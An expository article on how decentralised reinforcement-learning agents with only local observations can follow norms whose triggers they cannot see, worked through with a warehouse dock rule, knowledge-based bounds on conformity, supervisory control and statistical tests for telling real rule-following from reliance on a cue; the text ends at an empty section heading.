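# Can agents with only local observations follow rules that refer to non-local context?

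## What is a norm with a non-local trigger, and what can a decentralised learner see?

Some rules apply only under conditions that the agent bound by them cannot observe. For example, a warehouse robot at the entrance to an aisle must wait if a loading dock at the far end of the building is occupied, and go if it is free. The robot's sensors cover only a few cells of floor around it, so it cannot observe the dock. The dock is occupied in 30% of episodes (complete runs of the task). Whether the robot can follow this rule, and how it could learn to, are questions for multi-agent reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which several programs learn by trial and error in a shared environment. People face similar problems. A fisher may have to stop fishing when the total stock runs low, and a trader may be expected to shun a partner who cheated somebody else last month.

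The robot in the example is based on those in RWARE, a simulated warehouse described in *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks* (2020). RWARE has no dock rule, so the example adds one. RWARE's robots fetch requested shelves, observe a 3×3 grid around themselves and earn a reward only for completed deliveries. The warehouse is still in use. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) reports training on an 11×10 grid with 32 shelves, where each robot sees a fixed number of cells in every direction.

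### Norms, triggers and sanctions

A norm is a rule about behaviour that a group shares and usually backs with sanctions. A sanction is a penalty or sign of disapproval that follows a violation, such as lost points for the robot or a honk for a bad driver. Some accounts define norms entirely by sanctions. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) defines behaviour as normative when a customary pattern of approval or disapproval among a large group of strangers encourages it or discourages the alternative.

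A convention is one of several workable patterns of behaviour, which agents follow because others follow it. The warehouse could equally have required the robot at the dock to back out for the one at the aisle, as long as all the robots followed the same rule. In *Open Problems in Cooperative AI*, Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues (2020) distinguish conventions from norms by agents' interests. Conventions coordinate agents who want the same outcome, while norms add social rewards and sanctions where interests conflict. The dock rule can be either, depending on how the robots are rewarded. If all robots share the credit for every delivery, a robot loses nothing to the others by waiting. If each robot is rewarded only for its own deliveries, waiting reduces its reward, and a penalty for entering can give it a reason to wait.

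Crawford and Ostrom's *A Grammar of Institutions* divides such statements into five parts: who the statement binds, whether it obliges, permits or forbids, which action it concerns, under what conditions it applies, and what happens otherwise. For example, robots at the aisle entrance (who) must (obligation) wait (action) when the dock is occupied (condition), or else lose points (consequence). In their stricter vocabulary, a statement with all five parts is a "rule", and a "norm" lacks the "or else". The trigger is the condition under which the norm applies.

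Most norms have a trigger. *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2026) puts context-dependence first among the regularities that a theory of norms has to explain. Its example is loud speech, which may be welcome outdoors and rude in a cinema. That trigger is local, because a person in a cinema can see that they are in one. A trigger is non-local when the agent's current observation does not determine whether it holds. For example, an agent's view of an aisle can be the same in episodes where the dock is occupied and episodes where it is free.

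The dock rule is a two-way rule, meaning it requires one action when the trigger holds and another when it does not. Without the second half, it would be a ban, "do not enter the aisle while the dock is occupied", which requires nothing when the dock is free. A robot that never moves always obeys the ban, even with no information about the dock, but it breaks the two-way rule in every episode where the dock is free. The usual measure is the conformity rate, the share of decisions in which the agent does what the norm requires. With one decision per episode, the motionless robot scores 100% under the ban and 30% under the two-way rule. The best score a robot that does move can achieve depends on how much information about the dock it receives.

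### Why a trigger is out of sight

The dock is hidden by distance. That is the mildest case, since a longer-range sensor or a short drive would settle the matter.

Other triggers lie in the past. Suppose robots must stay out of an aisle for an hour after a chemical spill. If the floor dries within the hour, a robot's sensors can no longer detect the spill, so the robot needs a memory or a record of it. A robot that came on shift after the floor dried has no memory of the spill and needs a record.

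Some triggers are totals over a population. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) introduces a suite of multi-agent games, two of which are natural settings for such triggers. In Clean Up, players harvest berries that grow poorly once a shared river gets too dirty. In Commons Harvest, apples stop growing back in a patch that the players have picked bare. The games have no written norms, but the obvious candidates ("clean when pollution passes this level", "stop picking when the orchard is down to a tenth") refer to quantities that are spread over the map and changed by everyone's actions. Even a player with a perfect view of one spot sees only a sample of the total.

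The last group consists of other agents' private states. A rule might require a robot to give way to any robot whose battery is nearly flat, but a robot may not be able to see another's charge even when the two are side by side. *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL* (Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues, 2025) provides a clean example by pairing learning agents with scripted partners that repeat a fixed cycle of actions from a random starting point. The partner's place in its cycle is private, so a learner can only infer it by watching the partner's actions.

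Real rules often mix these. "Refuse to deal with someone who cheated elsewhere" concerns an event that is both distant and past.

An agent may still be able to infer a non-local trigger. The definition refers only to the current observation, but an agent usually also has its local history, which is everything it has observed and done so far in the episode. That history may contain a cue, which is anything that carries information about the trigger. For example, a line of robots backed up in the next aisle would be a cue that the dock is occupied. A public signal is a cue placed where several agents can see it, such as a traffic light over the aisle wired to a sensor at the dock. A blind agent, by contrast, is a test agent that receives no observations. Tessera and colleagues train blind agents to find out how much of a task can be solved without observations.

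### Hidden triggers and hidden rules

Suppose the robot drives into the aisle while the dock is occupied. It may have had the rule but no way to tell whether the dock was occupied. Or it may never have learned the rule, in which case a clear view of the dock would not have helped.

In game theory, players in a game of imperfect information lack some facts about the current situation, as poker players do, while players in a game of incomplete information lack common knowledge of the rules. Leibo and colleagues classify their Melting Pot games as both, because each player has only a partial view and nobody gives the players the rules. Much research on norm learning hides the rule from the agents. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents infer unknown norms by watching experienced agents. In *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a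 newcomer to a simulated community must work out a secret norm in a world it can see in full. Success on that test is evidence that an agent can infer rules, but not that it can follow a rule whose trigger it can't see.

In the opposite design, the robot would have the dock rule in its program but be unable to see the dock, so any failure would be due to missing information. Reinforcement learners usually start without the rule or a view of the dock. Such a robot is penalised on about three in ten entries to the aisle, with no pattern it can see. If it follows the rule poorly, that result alone does not show whether the cause is the missing rule or the missing view. The experimenter has to rerun the test with the dock in view, or with the rule supplied, and see which change helps.

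### States, observations and histories

The standard model of a team with partial views is the decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP, described in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution* (Amato, 2024). At each step the world is in some state *s*, which for the warehouse includes every robot's position and whether the dock is occupied. Each agent *i* chooses an action *aᵢ*. The state and the actions determine the probabilities of the next state and yield a single reward that the whole team shares. Each agent then receives its own observation *oᵢ*, which depends on the new state but normally reveals only part of it.

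The agent's local history *hᵢ* is the sequence of its own actions and observations up to that point. Its policy, written πᵢ(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*), gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's joint policy is the product of the individual ones:

π(**a** | **h**) = π₁(*a*₁ | *h*₁) × π₂(*a*₂ | *h*₂) × … × πₙ(*a*ₙ | *h*ₙ)

"Decentralised" here refers to the product form. No agent's term contains another agent's history, so what the robot beside the dock observes cannot directly affect the decision of the robot at the aisle.

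In these symbols, a trigger is a function *c*(*s*) that equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 otherwise. If the trigger is a past event, the state must include a record of it. The trigger is non-local for agent *i* if two possible states look the same to that agent but differ in *c*. If the local history is also the same in both states, the robot's policy must give "wait" the same probability in both, because that history is its only input.

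Amato warns that policies that use only the latest observation can be arbitrarily worse than those that use the whole history. For example, a robot that passed the occupied dock ten steps ago can use that fact only if its policy takes the history into account. Norm research uses both definitions of a policy. The Melting Pot games define it over the full history, while *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020) defines it over the current observation.

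Limited computation can also prevent a team from following a norm. Finding the best joint policy in a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which puts it in a far harder class of problems than planning with a full view of the state. A team can therefore fail to conform even when its histories contain all the information it needs, because no practical algorithm found the right policy.

A shared reward suits a team but works poorly for sanctions, because a penalty for one robot's violation lowers every robot's reward. In the mixed-motive counterpart, the partially observable Markov game, each player has its own reward, so a penalty can fall on the violator alone. *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning of Partially Observable Markov Games* (2022) notes that the players' rewards can be related in any way, so the model covers both cooperation and competition. The restriction on what each player sees is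 the same as in the shared-reward model.

### What training can supply

In decentralised learning, each agent updates its own policy from its own experience. The alternative that dominates the field is centralised training with decentralised execution: training uses information from all agents, and afterwards each acts on its local observations alone. According to *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), the training phase typically takes place in a simulator, where the full state is available. (A central controller that pooled every robot's observations while they worked would be a third arrangement, and would simply remove the problem wherever some robot could see the dock.)

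The boundary between centralised and decentralised training is not sharp. Amato points out that nobody has formally defined centralised training, and he counts any training that uses information unavailable during execution. By that standard, independent PPO, a popular method, is centralised whenever its agents share one neural network, because data from all of them updates it. Centralised training is also impossible in some settings. *A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (2021) gives the example of roads that human drivers share with self-driving cars, where the humans cannot broadcast their rewards to a training algorithm but can show disapproval by honking.

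Training in a simulator that displays the dock does not solve the problem for a robot that cannot see it. The most common design gives each agent an actor (its policy) and trains all the actors with a shared critic, a network that estimates how good the team's actions were. The critic is used only during training. It may take in the state of the dock, and its estimates push the actor towards some actions and away from others, but they can only adjust πᵢ(*aᵢ* | *hᵢ*), and the dock is not in *hᵢ*. For the same local history, episodes with an occupied dock push the actor towards waiting and episodes with a free dock push it towards going, so the actor learns only from the net push. If both errors are penalised equally and there is no cue, the robot ends up always going, because the dock is free 70% of the time. If there is a cue, such as the backed-up aisle, training can teach the robot to wait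 when the cue appears.

Copying a better-informed teacher can be worse than always taking the same action. *Guided Policy Optimization under Partial Observability* (Li, Xie and Lu, 2025) describes a game with two doors, each equally likely to be the correct one. The prize is worth 2 behind the left door and 1 behind the right. The teacher knows which door is correct and always opens it. A student who can't tell which is correct learns only the average of the teacher's actions, so it opens each door half the time and earns 0.75 on average. It would have earned 1 by always opening the left door. Similarly, a robot trained to copy a teacher who can see the dock would wait 30% of the time and go 70% of the time, regardless of the dock's state. It would therefore conform in 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 58% of episodes, compared with 70% if it always went.

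Privileged training can also prevent agents from learning to gather the information they lack. In the older version of the door game, the student can listen before choosing, for a small penalty. The teacher has no need to listen and never does, so a student that copies it never learns to listen. Amato describes a similar failure with critics that receive only the true state. These critics assign no value to gathering information, so the agents learn to open a door without listening first. Critics that receive both the history and the state avoid this bias.

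*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) calls the mismatch between such a teacher and its student the imitation gap. Mammadov, Zuidberg Dos Martires and Stork (2026), in *RAIL*, show that copying alone cannot close the gap, because some error must remain wherever the teacher acts differently in two states that look identical to the student. Their method restricts the teacher to a representation that the student's observations can also produce, so the teacher learns only behaviour that the student can reproduce. They had to stop the reward signal from altering that representation, because otherwise training reintroduced the teacher's private information and the policy no longer transferred. If applied to the dock, the method would produce a teacher that cannot see the dock either.

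## How much conformity does an agent's information allow?

Training cannot add information about the dock to the robot's local history, so that history limits how well the robot can follow the rule. The limit can be stated exactly, and much of the theory comes from distributed computing, which studies programs that run on separate machines and have access only to their own data and messages.

### The Knowledge of Preconditions principle

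Moses (2016), in *Relating Knowledge and Coordinated Action*, proposes the Knowledge of Preconditions principle: if a condition must hold whenever an agent performs an action, the agent must know that it holds whenever it acts. For example, a bank designs a cash machine to pay only customers with enough money in their accounts. If the machine cannot reach the bank's computers, it has to refuse Alice even though she has enough money, because it would have the same information if she were overdrawn. The bank's specification mentions only the state of the account, but no machine can meet it without information about that state.

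In the technical sense used here, an agent "knows" a fact if the fact is true in every possible situation that would give the agent the same local information. An agent doesn't need a mind to know something in this sense. Moses points out that a lamp's switch in the "off" position knows that the lamp is not lit. Knowing also requires no computation, so an agent knows everything its information implies, even what it could never work out.

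Suppose the robot enters the aisle without knowing that the dock is free. By the definition of knowledge, there is another possible situation in which the robot has the same local history but the dock is occupied. The robot's history determines its action, so it enters in that situation too, wrongly. A robot that never enters wrongly must therefore know, each time it enters, that the dock is free.

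Moses uses a second example to show that what an agent knows depends on what else could have happened. Four computers stand in a line, each holding a number, and the first must print the largest number and nothing else. The first computer holds 75 and receives the message "100" from its neighbour. If the neighbour is only reporting its own number, the first computer can't print 100, because the third might hold 150. But if each computer passes on the larger of its own number and the one it received from further down the line, the first computer can print 100, because it knows that no other number is larger. If there might be a fifth computer, even knowing all four numbers is not enough.

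An agent can also learn from not receiving a message. Suppose all the computers start together, a message takes one tick of the clock, and each computer forwards a number only if it is larger than any it has sent before. The first computer receives 100 at time 1 and then nothing. At time 3 it can infer that 100 is the largest, because a larger number from anywhere on the line would have arrived by then. Similarly, if a robot always receives a warning within ten seconds of the dock filling up, then after ten seconds without a warning it can infer that the dock was free ten seconds ago. It can't infer this if warnings can go missing.

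One of the principle's two assumptions is that the agent's local information completely determines whether it acts. Moses calls an action that meets this condition a "conscious action". His theorem therefore does not directly cover agents that randomise, or systems in which an outside scheduler decides when an agent may move, although he says that variants of it do. Randomising would not help the robot anyway, because its probability of entering would still depend only on its history.

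The other assumption, that the condition holds every time the agent acts, matters more for learning agents because learned behaviour rarely meets that standard.

### When the rule only has to hold most of the time

*Probably Approximately Knowing* (Zamir and Moses, 2020) extends the principle to requirements such as "when the robot enters, the dock must be free with probability at least 95%". In the paper's example, when Alice fires, Bob must fire at the same time with probability at least 95%, but each message between them has a 10% chance of getting lost. Alice sends two messages. Bob fires if at least one arrives, and he sends back "yes" or "no" to say whether he will. Alice then fires no matter what she hears. Both of her messages get lost only 1% of the time, so the two fire together in 99% of cases.

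This plan meets the requirement even though Alice sometimes fires when she is certain that Bob will not, because both her messages got lost and Bob's "no" arrived. So an agent can satisfy a probabilistic requirement without having good grounds for every action, as long as its grounds are good on average. Zamir and Moses prove that the probability that the condition holds when the agent acts equals the agent's average degree of belief in the condition at the moments when it acts. "Degree of belief" means the probability of the condition given the agent's local information. Alice's degree of belief is 1 after a "yes" (89.1% of cases), 0.99 after no reply (10%) and 0 after a "no" (0.9%), so her average degree of belief is 0.99.

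The theorem assumes only that, given any local information, the condition is independent of whether the agent acts. This is true of any fact about the present or past state of the world, including the state of the dock.

If the condition nearly always holds when an agent acts, the agent must therefore be nearly certain of it in nearly all of those cases. More precisely, if the condition holds in at least 1 − ε² of the cases where the agent acts, then the agent's belief is at least 1 − ε in at least 1 − ε of those cases. For a success rate of 99%, ε is 0.1, so the agent must be at least 90% sure in at least 90% of the cases where it acts. Alice can also improve her success rate by firing less often. If she holds fire after a "no", the chance that Bob fires when she does rises from 99% to about 99.9%.

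### The best possible score on the dock rule

The same reasoning gives the highest conformity rate that any robot can reach on a two-way rule. Let *p*(*h*) be the probability that the dock is occupied, given the local history *h*. After that history, waiting conforms with probability *p*(*h*) and going conforms with probability 1 − *p*(*h*). Randomising between them gives a weighted average of the two, which cannot exceed the larger. The best policy therefore takes the likelier state of the dock after each history and acts on it, and its conformity rate is the average over histories:

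best conformity rate = Σₕ P(*h*) × max{*p*(*h*), 1 − *p*(*h*)}

Without a cue, the probability that the dock is occupied is 30% whatever the robot has observed. The robot can therefore conform to the rule at most 70% of the time, which it achieves by always going.

Now suppose a queue of robots in the next aisle is a cue that the dock is occupied. The cue is right 90% of the time, meaning that the queue is present in 90% of episodes with an occupied dock and absent in 90% of episodes with a free one. The table gives the share of all episodes with each combination of dock state and queue presence, for this cue and for one that is right only 60% of the time.

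| Cue | What the robot sees | Dock occupied | Dock free | Better action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 90% of the time | Queue | 27% | 7% | Wait |
| Right 90% of the time | No queue | 3% | 63% | Go |
| Right 60% of the time | Queue | 18% | 28% | Go |
| Right 60% of the time | No queue | 12% | 42% | Go |

With the better cue, the robot should wait when it sees a queue and go otherwise, which conforms in 27% + 63% = 90% of episodes. With the weaker cue, seeing a queue raises the probability that the dock is occupied from 30% to 39%, but the dock is still more likely to be free. The robot should therefore go whether or not it sees a queue, which conforms in 28% + 42% = 70% of episodes, the same as with no cue.

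If the cue is right with probability *r*, waiting when the robot sees a queue is better only if 0.3*r* > 0.7(1 − *r*), which means *r* > 0.7. The cue has to be right more often than the robot would be if it always took the same action. (A cue that is right less than 30% of the time also helps, because the robot can do the opposite of what it indicates.) So a robot that ignores a 60% cue may have correctly learned that the cue doesn't help it choose.

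Weak cues can still help when combined. Suppose the robot has three cues, each right 60% of the time, with independent errors. All three correctly indicate an occupied dock in 6.5% of all episodes and wrongly indicate one in 4.5%. Waiting only when all three indicate an occupied dock raises the best score from 70% to 72%.

The bound takes the robot's histories as given, but the robot's actions partly determine them. If the robot drives past the dock first or asks another robot, it will have different histories and a different bound.

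The bound also weights both errors equally, but a reward may not. Suppose the robot loses 2 points for entering while the dock is occupied and 1 point for waiting while it is free. On average, it loses 0.6 points per episode if it always goes and 0.7 if it always waits. It loses only 0.52 if it follows the 60% cue, because wrongful entries fall from 30% of episodes to 12%. The robot should now follow the cue, even though that lowers its conformity rate from 70% to 60%. If the penalty for a wrongful entry is 10 points and there is no cue, the robot should always wait, and it conforms in only 30% of episodes. A low conformity rate can therefore result from successful training on unequal penalties.

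### Why a ban is different

A ban on entering while the dock is occupied has no such ceiling, because the Knowledge of Preconditions principle restricts only entering. The robot that never moves keeps its perfect score but delivers nothing. The cash machine is over-cautious in the same way when it keeps to its specification by refusing Alice, who has good credit.

A little information may not let an agent be less cautious. With the 90% cue, 3% of all episodes still have an occupied dock but no queue, so a robot that must never break the ban still can't enter. It can enter only if it observes something that rules out an occupied dock.

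A small change in the tolerance for error can have a large effect on how often an agent can act. Suppose the dock must be free in at least 95% of the cases where the robot enters. A robot with the 90% cue can meet that standard by entering whenever there is no queue, because the dock is then free 63 times out of 66 (95.5%). It can enter in two-thirds of all episodes. If the standard rises to 96%, no history is good enough, so the robot can never enter. A conformity rate for a ban therefore means little without the number of deliveries.

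Courts face the same choice of standard. Moses observes that if a legal system must jail only the guilty, its judges must know a defendant is guilty before jailing them. Taken literally, this requirement would leave most prisons empty. Zamir and Moses note that criminal courts accept proof of guilt beyond reasonable doubt, while civil courts in the UK decide on the balance of probabilities. With equal penalties, the best policy for the two-way dock rule uses the civil standard.

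### Acting together

Some rules require several agents to act at the same moment, and agents need much more than individual knowledge to follow them. Suppose two robots, A and B, must carry a long shelf into the aisle. They may go only if the dock is free, and if one starts without the other, the shelf falls. A has just passed the dock and sends B the message "free". Both robots now know that the dock is free, but they need more than this to follow the rule.

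A may start only if B starts, so A must know that B received the message. B can send a confirmation, but it might get lost. Since B may start only if A does, B must know that the confirmation arrived, and so on. Moses proves that this chain never ends. Each action is a necessary condition for the other, so when one robot must know something in order to act, its knowing is a necessary condition for the other robot's action too. By the same principle, the other robot must then know that the first one knows it, and the argument repeats. The robots therefore need common knowledge that the dock is free, which means that each knows it, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

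If messages can get lost, confirmations cannot produce common knowledge, however many the robots exchange. Zamir and Moses point out that in Alice and Bob's situation no protocol can coordinate an attack and also guarantee that neither ever attacks alone. Two changes would help. The robots could settle for a high probability of starting together, as Alice and Bob do. Or the warehouse could give them clocks and a channel on which every message arrives after exactly one tick, so that both know when the message has arrived and know that the other knows. (A public signal that both can see might do the same job.)

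Taking turns requires less knowledge. If B only has to enter after A, and A may enter only when the dock is free, then B needs to know that A knew the dock was free, but doesn't need the endless chain. The original dock rule requires even less, because it applies to one robot at a time and only that robot has to know the state of the dock.

### When local controllers can enforce a global rule

Several agents can also share the work of enforcing a rule, so that only some of them need the relevant information. Engineers study this in supervisory control theory, which describes a system as a sequence of events. Each controller can block some events but sees only some of what happens. *Think globally, act locally* (Rudie and Wonham, 1992) gives a necessary and sufficient condition for local controllers to enforce a global specification exactly, meaning that they allow every legal sequence of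 events and no others.

The condition requires the specification to be both controllable and co-observable. A specification is controllable if no event that the controllers are unable to block can turn a legal sequence into an illegal one. Co-observability concerns information. *Know Means No* (Ricker and Rudie, 2000) restates it in terms of knowledge, requiring that whenever an illegal event is about to happen, at least one controller that can block the event knows that it is illegal.

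More formally, co-observability fails if an event σ is possible but illegal after some legal sequence *s*, and every controller *i* that can block σ has a look-alike sequence *sᵢ* after which σ is legal. A look-alike gives the controller the same observations as *s*, and it can differ from one controller to another.

For example, suppose a gated aisle serves a north dock and a south dock. One controller sees only the north dock, and the other sees only the south dock. The gate opens only if neither controller has locked it. The rule that robots may not enter when *either* dock is occupied is co-observable, because any controller that sees an occupied dock has enough information to lock the gate.

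Under a different rule, robots may enter unless *both* docks are occupied. When both are occupied, the north controller cannot tell this from the case where only the north dock is occupied and entry is legal. The south controller has the same problem with its own dock. If the controllers lock the gate whenever they see an occupied dock, they block legal entries, but if they leave it open, they allow illegal ones. The rule is not co-observable, even though the controllers could decide every case by combining their views.

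The result depends on how the controllers' decisions combine. *Do What You Know* (Ritsuka and Rudie, 2021) describes later work that replaces the "any controller can block" arrangement with others. Suppose the gate stays shut unless at least one controller unlocks it, and each controller unlocks it when its own dock is free. The gate then stays shut only when both docks are occupied, so the controllers enforce the "both" rule perfectly. But they can no longer enforce the "either" rule, because neither ever knows that both docks are free.

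Controllers can also obtain co-observability by sharing observations, as in Komenda and Masopust (2015), *Computation of Controllable and Coobservable Sublanguages in Decentralized Supervisory Control via Communication*, but the timing matters. In an example from Ricker and Rudie, one controller sees event α, another sees event β, and a third event is legal only if α came before β. If the controllers share observations only after both events, they learn that both happened but not in which order, so they have to communicate earlier.

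Rules about shared totals are especially prone to this gap between joint and individual information. Tripakis and Rudie (2021), in *Decentralized Observation of Discrete-Event Systems*, describe a system that produces a's and b's and behaves correctly only if the two counts are equal. One observer sees only the a's and the other sees only the b's. Together they can always tell whether the counts match, but in some cases neither can tell alone. A shared stock is similar if one agent sees only what people take out and another sees only what they put back.

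In the original dock example, only the robot can stop itself from entering, so co-observability requires it to know when the dock is occupied, just as the Knowledge of Preconditions principle does. If a controller beside the dock could instead lock a gate at the aisle entrance, no robot would enter at the wrong time, even though the robot at the aisle would still have learned nothing about the dock.

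### How hard it is to find the right policies

Even when the agents have enough information between them, working out what each should do can be very hard. In *The Computational Complexity of Decentralized Discrete-Event Control Problems*, Rudie and Willems (1993) show that co-observability can be checked for two controllers in polynomial time, meaning that the time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of states. The time grows exponentially with the number of controllers, according to *Decentralized Supervisory Control with Communicating Supervisors Based on Top-Down Coordination Control* (2014). Rudie and Willems also show that no polynomial-time algorithm can build the controllers, even when suitable ones exist.

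Tripakis and Rudie report that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether the observers' complete records, pooled at the end, would be enough to tell good behaviour from bad. An algorithm can, however, decide whether at least one observer can always tell alone.

Dec-POMDPs, the standard model of a team with partial views, add probabilities and rewards. *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman, 2013) examines how hard it is to decide whether a policy can earn at least a given reward within a fixed number of steps. For one agent with a full view, the problem is P-complete, so a polynomial-time algorithm exists. For one agent with a partial view, it is PSPACE-complete, and known exact methods take exponential time in the worst case. For two or more agents with separate partial views, it is NEXP-complete, which rules out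 any polynomial-time algorithm. The worst case probably takes doubly exponential time (an exponential of an exponential).

In the proof, two agents each receive a position on an enormous grid and must choose a tile for it without knowing the other's position. They lose a point if they choose different tiles for the same position, or tiles that do not fit together on neighbouring positions. Any pair of positions can come up, so they can be sure of not losing a point only if both follow the same valid tiling of the whole grid. The problem is difficult because each agent's choice in one situation constrains the other's choices in a vast number of situations that the first agent cannot tell apart from the real one.

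With three or more agents, the problem remains NEXP-complete even if their combined observations always reveal the full state. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (2011) shows that it drops to NP-complete if, in addition, no agent's movements or observations depend on the others.

These are worst-case results. For a single robot deciding once whether to enter an aisle, the best policy can be calculated in a few lines of arithmetic.

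### Does ignorance remove the obligation?

A philosopher might object that a robot that can't know the dock is occupied does nothing wrong by entering. Pacuit, Parikh and Cogan defend a view of this kind in *The Logic of Knowledge Based Obligation*. In their example, Uma, a doctor, has no obligation to treat her neighbour Sam until his daughter Ann tells her that he is ill.

Their formal definition ranks complete histories of the world from better to worse. An action is good if every best continuation of events includes it, and an agent has an obligation to perform an action if only that agent can perform it and the agent knows that it is good. A robot with no cue never knows whether waiting or going is good, so under this definition it has no obligation to do either and violates none whichever it does.

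Pacuit and colleagues also define a weaker "default obligation", which depends on the agent's justified beliefs and can end when the agent learns something new. Uma has a default obligation to give a patient the drug that usually works best, but she loses this obligation when a nurse tells her that the patient is allergic to it. Likewise, if the robot may treat the dock's more common state as more plausible, it has a default obligation to go until it learns that the dock is occupied.

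Knowledge also creates obligations for other agents to share what they know. Ann is obligated to tell Uma that her father is ill, and the nurse is obligated to mention the allergy. In the warehouse, a robot parked beside the dock may be obligated to warn the robot at the aisle.

One argument against making obligation depend on knowledge is that it rewards ignorance. If looking at the dock would create an obligation to wait, a robot could avoid that obligation by never looking. Pacuit and colleagues offer the counterexample of a hospital whose patient is having a heart attack. The hospital "cannot plead ignorance", because it is obliged to be aware of her condition at all times. They say this case goes beyond their basic definition, because the hospital must set up procedures that keep its staff informed. A warehouse operator could similarly have a duty to install a sensor at the dock, even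 if the robot has no duty to wait when there is no sensor.

A duty to know is hard to express in formal logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Paradox of Epistemic Obligation (Åqvist 1967)* gives the example of a bank guard who ought to know that the bank is being robbed. Nobody can know something false, so if the guard knows the bank is being robbed, it is being robbed. Standard systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, then imply that the bank *ought* to be robbed. This absurd conclusion is a problem for those systems, and it doesn't excuse a guard who missed the robbery because he was asleep.

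Another reply is that "ought" has two senses. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca, in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, develop separate logics for an objective "ought" and a subjective one. Roughly, the objective sense depends on the facts and the subjective sense on what the agent knows. If the dock was occupied, the robot objectively ought to have waited, regardless of what it could see. The conformity rate measures behaviour against this objective standard, which is the one that matters for preventing collisions. To judge the robot, it is fairer to compare its rate with the best rate its information allows.

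## How can real conformity be told apart from chance and from local cues?

Because a robot's local history is the only input to its policy, the robot is equally likely to wait after the same history whether the dock is occupied or free. Once the history is fixed, its action therefore carries no further information about the dock. This assumes that the robot's randomness is private, meaning that the random numbers it uses to choose between actions have no connection with the dock. (If the robot and the dock's scheduler drew on the same random numbers, those numbers would be a hidden cue.)

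A robot can conform at a rate above chance only by using a cue, such as a queue, a memory or a message, so no experiment can show that it responds to the dock itself. An experiment can show which cue the robot uses and whether that cue still tracks the dock when circumstances change.

### Does following a proxy count as following the norm?

Suppose a queue forms in the next aisle nearly every time the dock is occupied, and the robot waits whenever it sees a queue. It might be following the dock rule or a queue rule that usually leads to the same action.

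On a strict view, an agent follows a norm only if the norm guides what it does. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz held a similar view about law. He thought that a law has authority if its existence is a reason to do what it requires and to set aside conflicting considerations (Bix 2023). Someone who has never wanted to steal conforms to the law against theft, but the law plays no part in their conduct. The dock rule likewise seems to play no part in the conduct of a robot that has only learned to stop for queues.

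The behavioural view ignores the agent's reasons. Anagnou and Salge (*In Search of Machine Normativity*, 2026) propose looking for norms in a group's observable behaviour first and investigating the mechanism only afterwards. They argue that a definition based on human psychology would cover only the norms that human-like minds produce. They ask whether a group has a norm, not whether one member follows it, but by the same reasoning we would judge the robot by its behaviour.

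The strict view must allow agents to use some proxies, because otherwise nobody could follow a rule with a non-local trigger. Drivers, for example, often stop at a red light without being able to see the traffic it protects. The view is more convincing when applied to two robots that have the same score and behave identically until a conveyor breaks. One has the dock rule and treats the queue as evidence about the dock, so it stops relying on queues once it learns that the broken conveyor is causing them. The other has learned only to wait when there is a queue.

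That difference is behavioural, so both sides can accept an experiment that separates the cue from the dock. They may still disagree about a robot whose cue never fails under any conditions that will occur in the warehouse, but that disagreement doesn't matter for preventing collisions.

### A worked example

Suppose the dock is occupied in 60 of 200 episodes. A visible "busy" cue, such as the queue, appears in 48 of those 60 and in 28 of the 140 episodes with a free dock. The robot waits in 75% of the episodes with the cue and never waits without it.

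| Cue | Robot's action | Dock occupied | Dock free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present | Waits | 36 | 21 |
| Present | Goes | 12 | 7 |
| Absent | Waits | 0 | 0 |
| Absent | Goes | 12 | 112 |

The robot conforms when it waits while the dock is occupied or goes when it is free. It did so in 36 + 7 + 112 = 155 of 200 episodes, or 77.5%. A robot that always went would have conformed in 140 (70%). If the true rate were 70%, the standard deviation over 200 episodes would be √(0.7 × 0.3 / 200), or about 3.2 percentage points. The robot's rate is about 2.3 standard deviations above 70%, and chance alone would produce a rate at least that high about one time in a hundred.

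A stricter comparison uses only the 57 episodes in which the robot waited, because in the others it acted as an always-going robot would have. Waiting was right in 36 of them and wrong in 21, which gives z ≈ 2.0.

Another baseline keeps the robot's 57 waits but assigns them to episodes at random. The expected conformity rate is 0.285 × 0.3 + 0.715 × 0.7 = 58.6%. The robot's actual rate is more than six standard deviations higher, so its actions are clearly connected with the dock. But waiting at random is worse than never waiting, so a robot could beat this baseline and still do worse than one that ignores the rule and always goes.

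The visible cue accounts for the robot's apparent response to the dock in both comparisons. When the cue is present, the robot waits in 75% of episodes whether the dock is occupied (36 of 48) or free (21 of 28). When the cue is absent, it never waits. By the bound from the previous section, a robot with only this cue can conform at most 80% of the time on average.

Real data would probably be less tidy. Suppose the robot had waited in 38 of the 48 episodes and 19 of the 28, or 79% and 68%. With so few episodes, that gap is only about 1.1 standard deviations, too small to show that the robot is sensitive to the dock beyond the cue. Ruling out a second cue takes many more episodes than showing that the robot beats chance.

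Information theory expresses the same comparison in a form that also works for complicated observations. The mutual information between an action *A* and the dock's state *D* is the average amount that either one reveals about the other:

I(*A*; *D*) = Σ p(*a*, *d*) log₂ [p(*a*, *d*) / (p(*a*) p(*d*))]

The mutual information between two variables is zero only if they are independent. In the example, the robot's action carries 0.14 bits of information about the dock, and the cue carries 0.24 bits. Conditional mutual information, I(*A*; *D* | *C*), is the information the action gives about the dock beyond what the cue *C* already gives. Here it is exactly zero. If it were positive, the robot would have a second source, such as a memory of passing the dock. If we replace *C* with the robot's whole local history, the conditional mutual information is zero for every robot.

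### Constant actions and blind agents

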